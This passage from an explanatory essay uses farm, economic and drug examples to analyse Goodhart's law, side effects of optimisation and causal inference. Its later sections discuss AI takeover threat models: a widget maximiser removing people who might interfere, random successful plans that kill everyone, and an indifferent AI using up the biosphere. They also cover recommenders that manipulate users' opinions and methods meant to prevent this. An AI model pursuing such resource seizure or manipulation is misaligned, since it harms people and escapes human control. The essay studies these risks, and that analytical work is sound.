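which gives b = (1 − kp)/(1 − k²), as long as neither effort would be negative. If k is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and drill leaves her with less energy for discussion. If k is negative, they are complements, perhaps because the same preparation serves both.

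| Pay per unit of drill | Discussion, k = −0.5 | Discussion, k = 0 | Discussion, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 |

When k = 0, she puts the same effort into discussion, the unpaid task, whatever the school pays for drill. The same holds for any separable cost, quadratic or not, meaning one that splits into a part for a and a part for b, as long as the reward for b doesn't depend on a. She then chooses b by comparing its own reward with its own cost, and p appears in neither.

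Records of how much drill and discussion different teachers do would not reveal k, because energetic teachers may do more of both. This could offset the competition between the tasks and leave no correlation even when k is 0.5.

The interaction also affects how much the school should pay. Suppose a unit of drill is worth 2 to the school and a unit of discussion is worth 1, and that the school measures drill without error. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives the best rate of pay for drill as 2 − k. The school should pay 2 if the costs are separable and 1.5 if k = 0.5. If k = −0.5, it should pay 2.5, because paying for drill then also brings more discussion.

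In an extreme case, how burdensome a worker finds his job depends only on the total attention he gives across his tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time, but cannot measure his courtesy or care, without which the job is worthless to her. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all his attention to speed. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, provided he is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

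An employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another worker the rest. If one teacher drills students and another leads discussions, a bonus for drilling no longer gives the second teacher a reason to neglect discussions.

### Hidden compensation

Many methods for working out causes from correlations assume faithfulness, which means roughly that a correlation is zero only if the causal diagram implies that it is. The assumption fails if two causal paths cancel exactly, as with the drain and its ditch, but its defenders usually argue that such a coincidence is very unlikely.

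Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that the purpose of some systems, such as thermostats, is to cancel effects. When cold weather cools a room, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at about 20 degrees. Records from a whole winter would show almost no correlation between the weather and the room's temperature, even though the weather directly affects it.

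Kennaway simulated a simple controller of this kind. An outside disturbance D and the controller's output O add up to a quantity P, and the output rises or falls in proportion to the gap between P and its target. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations.

| Pair | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and P | Direct | 0.043 |
| Output and P | Direct | 0.002 |
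| Disturbance and output | Only by way of P | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, neither of the two direct connections produces a detectable correlation, and the only strong correlation is between two quantities that are not directly connected. Longer records would not reveal the direct connections, nor would different parameters, as long as the controller can keep up with the disturbance.

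Measuring more variables may not help much either. In another run, Kennaway assumed that an observer could measure the output and all but a tenth of the variance in the disturbance. The sum of the two measured quantities had a correlation of just 0.13 with P, because P varied much less than the unmeasured part of the disturbance.

The same thing can happen on farms. Suppose farmers in another district already use up to two doses of insecticide a year, and each dose raises the yield and drives away four pairs of birds. A warden puts up nest boxes where spraying is heavy, and the boxes attract as many pairs as the spray has driven away. He has enough boxes to replace eight pairs on each plot. Every plot has an average of 20 pairs however much its owner sprays, so yield and the number of birds are unrelated.

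The first buyer can safely choose the plot with the highest yield, since its nest boxes come with it. The second buyer starts with an unsprayed plot and applies four doses. These drive away 16 of its 20 pairs, the boxes replace eight, and he ends up with 12. Had he stopped at two doses, he would have kept all 20. He could use the records to predict the effects of up to two doses, but not of more.

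Compensation blocks this route only while it keeps up with the disturbance, which must be, in Kennaway's words, "of a magnitude and speed that the control system can handle". A warden who visits once a year might miss a plot that its owner sprays in spring. If the council stops paying the warden and his boxes come down, a plot with two doses will drop to 12 pairs even though its owner hasn't changed anything.

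Compensation can also move the harm elsewhere. Kennaway describes a candle burning next to a thermostat. The thermostat turns down the heating, so the temperature beside it stays the same while the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who measured the temperature only beside the thermostat would conclude that the candle had no effect on it.

Kennaway recommends looking for a hidden controller by disturbing a variable that one would expect to move. If it stays put despite a clear causal path, the next step is to look for something else that changes in the opposite direction. In the sprayed district, the number of nest boxes rises with the number of doses, and anyone who noticed this could ask how many boxes were left.

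*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies feedback control to measures that stand in for a goal. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's steam supply to match demand. The talk argues that optimising a measure is useful only as long as improvements in the measure match improvements in the goal, and that this match matters for Goodhart's law, rather than the correlation between measure and goal.

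While the governor works, the engine's speed has little correlation with its load, even though a heavier load slows the engine, because the governor compensates by opening the valve. Once the valve is fully open, the governor can no longer compensate, and any extra load reduces the speed. The earlier correlation can't be used to predict where this point lies.

### Reactions by other people

Fertiliser that directly affects only the crop can still affect the birds by changing what a neighbour does. Suppose the second buyer's harvest impresses the farmer next door, who drains a marsh to grow more wheat. If the buyer's birds fed in that marsh, there is now a causal path from his fertiliser to his birds through the neighbour's decision.

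The economist Robert Lucas made reactions of this kind central to economics in 1976. He criticised using past statistical relations to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and each point of inflation above what they expect lowers unemployment by half a point from its usual 5%. In the records, years with 4% inflation have 4% unemployment. A government that keeps inflation at 4% will get 4% unemployment at first. But once people expect 4% inflation and set their wages accordingly, unemployment returns to 5%.

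Expected inflation was unrelated to actual inflation in those records because it hardly changed, like the number of insects in the unsprayed district. The policy changed expected inflation, so a forecast that treated it as fixed was wrong.

According to *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), Lucas concluded that only models built on "deep parameters", meaning people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources, were reliable for judging policies. In principle, a model that describes what people want and what they can do can predict how they will react to a policy that nobody has tried. But tastes and technology can change with policy too, and the 2015 post, as its title indicates, applies Lucas's criticism to the models of his own school.

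Rewards give people a reason to look for new methods. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In their model of this effect, the person who wants the reward finds and changes a cause of the measure that had been constant or unobserved. Before the reward, hardly anyone bred cobras, so the number of dead cobras was a reasonable sign of how many wild cobras people had killed.

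Machine learning researchers study similar reactions under the name "strategic classification". A program scores people, such as job applicants, who then change their features to get a better score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat each change as an intervention in a causal diagram. They call a change gaming if it raises the score but not the quality the score is meant to predict, and improvement if it raises both.

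The running example is a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the policy leads applicants to improve. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions don't change applicants' skill. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

Even a score that uses only a symptom of skill can affect skill, depending on what applicants find costly. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a feature x raises skill one for one, and skill raises a second feature, z. We can think of x as study and z as a test result. The score depends only on z, but an applicant can change both x and z directly. Changing them by s and t costs her

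(C₁₁s² + 2C₁₂st + C₂₂t²)/2,

with the units chosen so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. Her best response is to change z by C₁₁ and x by −C₁₂, so her skill changes by −C₁₂.

If the costs are separable, C₁₂ is zero and her skill doesn't change, just as the pay for drill didn't affect discussion when k was zero. If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1.25 and C₁₂ is −0.75, studying makes it easier to raise the test result, and her skill rises by 0.75. If C₁₂ is +0.75 instead, raising the result makes studying harder, and her skill falls by 0.75.

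Miller and colleagues also prove that designing scores that lead people to improve is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the features. Earlier work had mostly avoided this problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that the original form of strategic classification assumed that true outcomes don't change when people modify their features. The paper drops this assumption and proposes a way to train a classifier that allows for changes in both the features and the outcomes.

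*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that causal models of this kind often overstate people's control over their features. People usually cannot set an observed feature directly. They change something unobserved, which then changes the feature. A higher test result may come from studying or from buying the answers, so it can be meaningless to ask whether the result is a causal feature. The objection affects how the diagram should be drawn, but the diagram is still needed, because whether Y will change depends on which unobserved thing people alter.

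### Which way the variable moves

The argument so far doesn't determine whether Y goes up or down. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell claims that variables left out of the objective often go to extreme values.

*Edge instantiation* illustrates this with a system that maximises the number of smiling faces. To get the most smiles, the system has to make each one as small as possible, so it produces tiny images that are nothing like what its designers intended. A random choice among all the things that count as smiles would not have gone so far wrong, because the extreme size results from maximising the number.

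Size and number draw on the same limited material here, and Russell's claim doesn't follow without some link of this kind. Suppose an optimiser chooses x and y to make x as large as possible. If x + y cannot exceed 10 and neither can be negative, it sets y to zero, an extreme value. If the only limit is that x cannot exceed 10, every value of y is equally good. If x cannot exceed 10 − (y − 4)², the optimiser sets y to exactly 4, a moderate value, however strong the optimisation. y goes to an extreme if moving it further in that direction always allows a larger x. The hedge in the bean field stayed at a fifth because its benefit to the crop had a peak.

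Whether a variable goes to an extreme also depends on how ambitious the target is. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI system that makes widgets. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30, while taking over the global widget industry produces 10,000. A system that maximises widget production has reason to take over the industry, but one with a target of exactly 15 can meet it with efficient methods alone.

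The post shows that a modest target may not be enough to prevent extreme actions. If the system loses (v − 15)² for making v widgets, its expected loss is the variance of v plus the squared distance of its average from 15. Once the average is 15, the system can still lower its expected loss by reducing the variance to an unusually small value. In an unpredictable world, this could mean building spare capacity, controlling suppliers and removing people who might interfere.

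*AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's claim on other grounds. It argues that extreme values are likely only if the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. A very capable system that is unsure about the universe would prefer reversible actions and would gather knowledge before committing itself. Readers replied that gathering knowledge can require extreme measures, such as taking over much of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. The post also concedes that caution may not make human survival more likely, because a system that had stored human DNA might regard eliminating us as reversible. Uncertainty gives an optimiser a reason to keep its own options open, but this doesn't protect variables that don't affect those options.

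These arguments all concern variables that help or hinder the optimiser, but many side effects fall on variables that do neither. An irrigation scheme, for example, may help or harm birds, though nobody chose it for its effect on them. On this view, unplanned effects have no fixed sign, so an optimiser with many side effects will do some good and some harm to the variables its objective leaves out.

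*changes to an optimised thing make it worse*, an essay from 2026, argues that an action's side effects on Y tend to be harmful if Y has already been optimised. It describes a traveller on another planet who tries to improve a local watch. He replaces a gear with one made of a different alloy, removes a spring that had been compensating for expansion in the heat, and smooths an uneven disc whose shape had accounted for the planet's elliptical orbit. Every step from the top of a hill leads down, and so do most steps near the top. The essay argues that when there are many dimensions, a change to something near its optimum is almost certain to make it worse.

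A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a watch has 100 adjustable features, and that its quality falls with the square of its total distance r from the best setting. An unplanned change moves it by a distance s in a random direction. The new squared distance is

r² + s² + 2rs × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction that leads straight away from the best setting. The cosine averages zero, so quality falls by s² on average, wherever the watch started. With 100 features, the cosine is usually within about 0.1 of zero.

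Now let s be 1. A perfect watch always gets worse. The chance of an improvement is less than one in a million at a distance of 1 from perfection, about 31% at a distance of 10, and about 48% at a distance of 100. A badly tuned watch still loses 1 on average, but gains or losses of around 20 are common, so the average loss barely reduces its chance of improving. That chance also depends on the size of the change. At a distance of 10, a change of 0.1 improves the watch 48% of the time, while a change of 10 almost never does.

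An unplanned effect on Y is about as likely to help as to harm if Y was poorly tuned or the effect is small, and probably harmful if Y was well tuned and the effect is large. The model assumes that quality curves downwards in every direction and that the change has no preferred direction. A shared resource violates the second assumption, because the optimiser takes the resource from Y exactly when doing so helps U.

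The tuning must also have been for something somebody cares about. Natural selection has fitted birds to their food and surroundings, so a chemical new to them is more likely to harm than help them. The same is true of mosquitoes, so if a new chemical reaches them by accident, a farmer who wants fewer bites can expect to benefit.

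## When the options are themselves plans of action

A farmer who writes down several ways of raising his yield, compares them and carries out the best one has both selected and intervened. He selects by comparing the plans, which changes nothing on his land, and crossing one out has no effect on the others. He intervenes when he carries out the chosen plan and changes his land. Many capable optimisers work this way, including engineers and AI systems that plan ahead.

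The selection theorem applies to the farmer's choice, but he is now choosing from a pool of plans. He can learn very little about that pool from how yields and birds vary across existing plots, and the pool's average may be far from what he has today.

### Searching inside a model

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimisers into two loose clusters. A selection process can try an option, evaluate it and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process has a single path, such as the one flight of a heat-seeking missile, in which every turn matters and changes which turns are still possible.

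Control is similar to intervention but narrower, because it involves steering by feedback. A farmer who sprays once and never checks the result has intervened without controlling anything.

If a process selects from a known set of options, we can compare its output with a random member of the set. A controller takes only one path, so to make the same comparison we have to decide which other paths to count and how likely each was. Demski calls this situation "very subjective", and the same difficulty arises whenever we average over plans.

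Many optimisers use both selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by searching through many in a model of the game. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a very powerful one. The search can only be as good as its model, but the whole system's success depends on the real game. Demski doesn't define selection and control exactly, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process.

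In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the main dangers during the search for a plan are regressional and extremal Goodhart. The plan with the highest predicted yield is likely to be one whose yield the model overestimates, and it may also be unlike any plan on which the model's predictions have been checked. Causal Goodhart mostly arises when the farmer acts, because he has to dig a drain to test it.

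The boundary isn't sharp, though. A buyer who digs test pits on every plot she inspects may disturb the nests, so her search can change the plots she is choosing from. If a planner's model correctly included all the drain's effects, the search would account for the relation the drain breaks. Within the search, then, a causal failure is another error in the model.

### The theorem for a pool of plans

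For each plan, let U be the yield it would produce and Y the number of pairs of birds that would remain afterwards. If the farmer weights the plans by U alone, the proof of the selection theorem needs no changes. When Y is mean-independent of U across the plans, the plan he chooses has an expected Y equal to the pool mean, however many plans he considers. (If he ranks the plans by predicted yield, Y has to be mean-independent of the prediction.)

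Farm records can't show whether this condition holds, because they cover existing plots, which differ in their minerals and trees. The plans differ in their chemicals, ditches and ploughing, and perhaps nobody in the district has tried some of them.

Suppose a farmer in a new district has a plot with 5 tonnes per hectare and 20 pairs of birds. He considers six plans, all equally likely to come to mind.

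| Plan | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Pairs of birds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a little fertiliser | 5.5 | 20 |
| Plough up the rough grass | 5.5 | 4 |
| Sow the crop more densely | 6.5 | 16 |
| Spray all summer | 6.5 | 8 |
| Irrigate and fertilise | 7.5 | 18 |
| Drain the wet corner and spray | 7.5 | 6 |

The plans average 12 pairs at each of the three yields, so Y is mean-independent of U. If the farmer tosses a coin between the two plans with the highest yield, he can expect 12 pairs, the same as from a plan picked at random. He started with 20 pairs, so he can expect to lose eight. That loss comes from carrying out a plan from this pool, and selecting for yield doesn't add to it on average.

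In general,

expected change in Y from today = (pool mean − Y today) + Cov(w, Y).

The selection theorem makes the second term zero and says nothing about the first.

Whether the second term is zero depends on the probabilities of the plans as well as their effects. Suppose the six plans stay the same, but the farmer often works with a drainage contractor, so draining comes to mind three times as often as irrigating, while each of the three yields remains as likely as before. The plans that yield 7.5 tonnes now average 9 pairs and the pool mean is 11, so selecting for yield lowers the average by a further two pairs.

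The bounds on selection, including the one behind Taylor's quantilizer, apply to plans too. They help only if one can assume that harmful plans are rare in the pool before selection.

For a farmer, this may be reasonable. His pool consists of things farmers do, and doing one at random leaves most of the country as it was. A very capable system's pool might include ways of rearranging much of the world. Carrying out one of those at random could leave the world in something like a random state, and almost no possible arrangement of a city's atoms contains a city. Kwa and Thomas's name for a return to the pool mean, "catastrophic Goodhart", is easier to defend here, because the result could be a disaster compared with today even if selection did no harm in the theorem's sense.

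### Random plans that succeed

Rob Bensinger argues that for very hard goals, independence across plans fails almost completely. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with weights that depend on length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a human mind as software). He claims that executing the plan would very probably kill everyone.

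Bensinger's first reason is that succeeding at something so hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. Human bodies, and the air, water and food we live on, are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival system. Bensinger thinks the danger is in the plans themselves, so they would be dangerous even if whatever produced them wasn't self-aware and didn't dislike us.

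Here U is 1 if a plan achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if people survive. Most possible plans are nonsense or achieve very little, so the pool mean of Y is presumably high. The danger comes from selecting the plans that succeed, unlike in the previous case, where a random option was already terrible.

An invented example shows how hard such a dependence would be to notice. Suppose one plan in a billion succeeds, and 99% of the successful plans are lethal, compared with one in a million of the others. The correlation between success and lethality across the pool is about 0.03. A random sample of a million plans would contain about one lethal plan on average, and probably no successful ones. Yet selecting for success raises the chance of a lethal plan from about one in a million to 99%.

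Bensinger restricts his claim to goals that are hard enough. There are many harmless ways to fetch a cup of coffee, so learning that a plan succeeds at this barely changes the probability that somebody dies. A planner's good record on easy goals is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave on hard ones.

Critics have objected to how the argument weights plans. Bensinger says that the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous, but the more numerous plans need not carry most of the weight. In the usual scheme, each extra binary digit in a plan's description halves its weight. Suppose a plan that seizes the world's resources has a 90% chance of success and a modest plan has a 10% chance. Conditioning on success favours the seizure plan by a factor of nine. If that plan takes ten more digits to describe, its initial weight is 1,024 times smaller, so the modest plan is still more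 than 100 times as likely after conditioning.

However, an instruction to acquire a lot of computing power and work out the rest later could be much shorter than a detailed modest plan, and then both factors would favour the dangerous option. Nobody has calculated the lengths of such plans for a realistic goal.

The critics also point out that much of the danger depends on the assumption that the optimiser looks for the plan *most* likely to succeed. If it stops at the first plan that seems good enough, the outcome depends on the order in which it considers the plans.

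Bensinger also holds that current machine learning is heading towards systems that resemble randomly drawn plans more than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Critics reply that training adjusts one network step by step, which favours some solutions over others, rather than drawing at random from all the networks that score well. They add that learning from human writing may give a network partly human habits of thought. They also argue that one can describe any process that produces plans as random sampling from some distribution, so the description supports no conclusion until somebody specifies the distribution.

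Defenders of the argument answer that our biology and culture give human plans many peculiarities. They expect artificial networks to lack these, and to differ from us much more than any two people do from each other. Bensinger also argues that a system can predict humans well without being like one, just as a good model of clouds doesn't have to be a cloud.

This seems to be a good argument against assuming independence when the goal is very hard. It doesn't show how strong the dependence is in the pools that real systems draw from, and most of the disagreement is about those pools.

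### Whether indifference protects people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a very capable AI system would not leave us alone even if it were completely indifferent to us. The biosphere contains energy, and the system could use that as well as the sun's. If it enclosed the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze, even if it had no use for the energy in our bodies. It would also gain by preventing us from building a competitor. This is the same competition for resources that drives a variable the objective doesn't mention to its minimum.

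In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase the system's resources by only between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its development by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of causes.

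The same is true of the farmer who would spray to save a penny, even though spraying would remove eight pairs of birds. If he valued each pair at a fifth of a penny, he would not spray.

Soares replied that he was only discussing a system that didn't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that a system would care slightly about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved version of that thing, which he wouldn't count as our survival. So they mostly agree about the consequences of a preference that is exactly zero, but disagree about how likely that is and whether a small preference would be for people as they are.

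Christiano thought there was roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, but he considered pure indifference a less likely cause than several others, especially conflict between powerful AI systems. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it might give one of them a much larger share at the expense of its rivals. The disadvantage of sparing people is then no longer tiny for any system competing with others. Another participant first put the chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%. Both participants describe these as rough personal estimates.

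### No incentive versus no effect

Causal diagrams can be used to state what indifference does and doesn't guarantee. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams that include an agent's decision and its utility, the objective it maximises. Roughly, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the decision's effect on X, considered apart from its other effects, would change the agent's utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a causal path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

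In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, which influence what they click on, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance by provoking strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions then no longer affects the objective, so the system has no incentive to do it.

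But an agent can still affect a variable that it has no incentive to control. The buyer who sprayed insecticide had no incentive to harm birds, since in that district they didn't affect his yield, but he still lost eight pairs. Whether an agent can affect a variable depends only on the first part of the path, from the decision to the variable. Without that part, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes in a study of the related idea of intention, an agent can't cause any outcome of the variable, "intentionally or otherwise". If only the later part is missing, the agent has no reason to change the variable but may change it anyway. Everitt and colleagues say that their criterion ignores side effects, even those that every optimal policy would have.

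Armstrong and Gorman's *counterfactual control incentives* (2021) criticised the concept of a control incentive. In response, researchers who use the concept agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They added that the problem is worse when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent.

For example, the posts that most interest a user, given what he already believes, might also be the ones most likely to radicalise him. A system that picks the most interesting posts will then radicalise him even if his future opinions don't affect its score. Across the possible recommendations, those with the highest U also have the largest effect on Y. The selection theorem rules out this kind of dependence, but removing an incentive does not prevent it.

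The example comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, who generalise the idea behind the redesigned recommender. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good objective for it and easy to do damage by manipulating it on purpose. People's political beliefs may be an example. Let Z be the delicate variable and let ā be a default action. The system then gives each action a the score

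U(a, with Z as it would have been under ā).

The action gets credit for what it achieves by other paths, but none for what it achieves by changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective ranks its actions as if the person would still be standing there, so pushing is useless to it, and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When they made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, for an average reward of 1.43.

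They also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, and the researchers treated these preferences as delicate. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A system that predicts well shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not its objective rewards this.

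Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the delicate variable be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. One example can show that a variable isn't stable, but they describe proving stability as an open problem.

The method also has practical difficulties. Designers have to draw the right diagram and choose a default, which could be a trusted policy, a rule for how Z normally changes, or Z's present value. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific score, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

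### Trials that would reveal the dependence

Researchers can test by experiment whether U and Y are dependent across plans, but they would have to try many plans, each on randomly chosen subjects, and estimate each plan's effect on both U and Y. A trial of one plan isn't enough because it can't show how the effects of different plans vary together.

Technology companies already have data of this kind because they run many randomised experiments on their products. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use such data to estimate whether changes that raise one outcome also tend to raise another. The method is meant for finding quick measures that can stand in for slow ones, such as subscriber retention, but the same calculation works for an unmentioned variable.

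The correlation between treatments' estimated effects on two outcomes is a biased estimate of the correlation between their true effects. Consider the dry district, where moist soil helps both crops and birds and the correlation between them is 0.3. Suppose researchers run many trials there, each with half the plots treated. In some trials the treated half will happen to contain more of the moist plots, so both yield and birds will seem to have improved. Even if none of the treatments had any effect, the estimated effects on yield and birds would still have a correlation of 0.3 across trials. Bibaut and colleagues show that adding more trials does not remove this bias unless the trials also get larger.

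One solution is to randomly split each trial's subjects into two halves, then estimate the effect on U from one half and the effect on Y from the other. A chance surplus of moist plots in one half then doesn't affect the estimate from the other. Provenzano (2026) used this method in *The Noise Is the Signal* on 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies for a slow business outcome.

In Provenzano's data, the measures whose chance errors were most closely correlated with those of the slow outcome also tended to move with it when the company changed something (rank correlation 0.65). The correlation between chance errors largely reflects how a measure and the outcome go together among customers, so natural variation can be informative about deliberate changes, though it took experiments to find that out. Many researchers expect correlations between customers to be misleading here. For example,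 people who click more may also buy more, while a click-bait headline raises clicks and lowers sales. A few experiments dominated the results, so for a typical measure the 262 experiments gave only about as much information as ten.

For a planner, the trials should use plans from its own pool, because plans that people have tried in the past may be much less extreme than the ones it would consider. Our farmer's advisers could draw plans at random from everything he might think of, try each on randomly chosen plots and leave other plots untouched. Comparing the treated plots with the untouched ones would show how far the pool mean is from the present state. Comparing the plans that raise yield most with the rest would show whether selecting for yield makes things worse.

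They should look at the average number of birds at each level of yield, because a covariance detects only a straight-line trend. They should also include extra plans from the top of the ranking, because a random sample would contain few of them.

Small trials miss harm that appears only when every farm adopts the same plan. If a plan's worst outcome is irreversible, nobody should try it just to see what happens. Evidence about such a plan has to come from models and from trials of milder plans, which may not resemble it.

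## Natural variation compared with deliberate change

There is a real version of the farmland comparison in medicine. Some people have a high level of one kind of cholesterol because of their genes, and others have raised theirs with a drug. Researchers measured blood pressure in both groups, though nobody was trying to change it.

### Two routes to higher HDL

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle, including high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and low-density lipoprotein (LDL). *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) draws on observational studies in which an extra 0.4 mmol/L of HDL cholesterol is associated with a 22% lower risk of coronary heart disease. LDL cholesterol increases the risk. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles, so blocking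 it should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol. Drug companies became interested after 1990, when researchers in Japan found people whose mutations left them with no measurable CETP, very high HDL cholesterol and somewhat lower LDL cholesterol.

Here HDL cholesterol is the objective, U, and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is the unmentioned variable, Y.

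Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, estimated the effects of genetically lower CETP. For each microgram per millilitre less CETP, HDL is 0.23 mmol/L higher, while systolic blood pressure is almost unchanged, at 0.21 mmHg lower.

The drug torcetrapib also blocks CETP. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in which 15,067 patients took either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%, as intended, but systolic blood pressure had risen by 5.4 mmHg. Major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent than in the control group, and deaths were 58% more frequent.

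The organisers had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, but stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), blood pressure also rose by 0.9 mmHg in the control group, so the drug itself accounts for about 4.5 mmHg. Deaths were rare in both groups, at 1.2% with torcetrapib and 0.8% without.

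### Mendelian randomisation

Comparing people with high and low HDL would be a poor way to find out what raising HDL does, because HDL and blood pressure have shared causes, such as exercise and body weight.

Mendelian randomisation avoids most of this problem by comparing people with different variants of a gene. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies at random, so people with different variants should be alike, on average, in everything the gene doesn't affect. *Separating the Mechanism-Based and Off-Target Actions of Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors* (Sofat, Hingorani and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a natural randomised trial. In the paper's data, variants of the CETP gene had no link with age, body mass index or smoking.

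With a single variant, the calculation is a division:

effect of CETP on Y = (difference in Y between genotypes) / (difference in CETP between genotypes).

People with two copies of one common variant have 0.47 micrograms per millilitre less CETP than people with none, and 0.13 mmol/L more HDL. That is 0.28 mmol/L more HDL for each microgram per millilitre less CETP, close to the 0.23 that Schmidt and colleagues obtained by combining several variants in and around the CETP gene.

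*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) lists the three assumptions behind the method. The variant must be associated with the exposure, here the level of CETP. It must share no uncontrolled cause with the outcome. And it must affect the outcome only through the exposure, much as philosophers require of a "surgical" intervention.

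Common variants change CETP much less than torcetrapib does, so Sofat and colleagues put the two on the same scale. They combined genetic data on up to 67,687 people with trials of the drug in 17,911. Two copies of the variant raise HDL about as much as 10 mg of torcetrapib, a sixth of the dose in the trials. If blood pressure rises in proportion to the dose, 10 mg should raise it a sixth as much as the trial dose does.

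| | HDL (mmol/L) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the variant | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Torcetrapib 10 mg, calculated | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| Torcetrapib 60 mg, measured | +0.78 | +4.47 |

The 95% confidence interval for the variant's effect on pressure runs from −0.28 to 0.60, so the data are consistent with no effect. The gap between 0.16 and 0.72 is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large roughly one time in 60. This is good but not conclusive evidence of a real difference, and other measurements support it. The drug and the variant moved eight measures of blood fats in the same directions, but only the drug changed sodium and potassium.

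### A path that bypasses the target

Animal experiments give a more direct answer. Torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in animals that have no CETP, such as rats and mice, so the rise in these animals cannot come from blocking CETP. A related drug, anacetrapib, does not raise their blood pressure.

Forrest, Bloomfield and colleagues (2008), in *Torcetrapib-induced blood pressure elevation is independent of CETP inhibition*, also found that torcetrapib raises the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. Schmidt and colleagues think this may explain the higher blood pressure. Joy and Hegele (2008), in *The failure of torcetrapib*, read the animal results differently and conclude that aldosterone probably doesn't cause the rise in pressure, even though the two occur together.

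Either way, the causal diagram has at least two arrows leaving the drug. One goes to CETP and on to HDL, and the other goes to blood pressure by some route that avoids CETP. Mendelian randomisation on the CETP gene can estimate only effects that start at CETP. Its finding that lowering CETP hardly affects blood pressure seems to have been right, but it doesn't cover a particular drug's other effects. The second buyer's insecticide similarly harmed birds by a path that had not affected the district's records.

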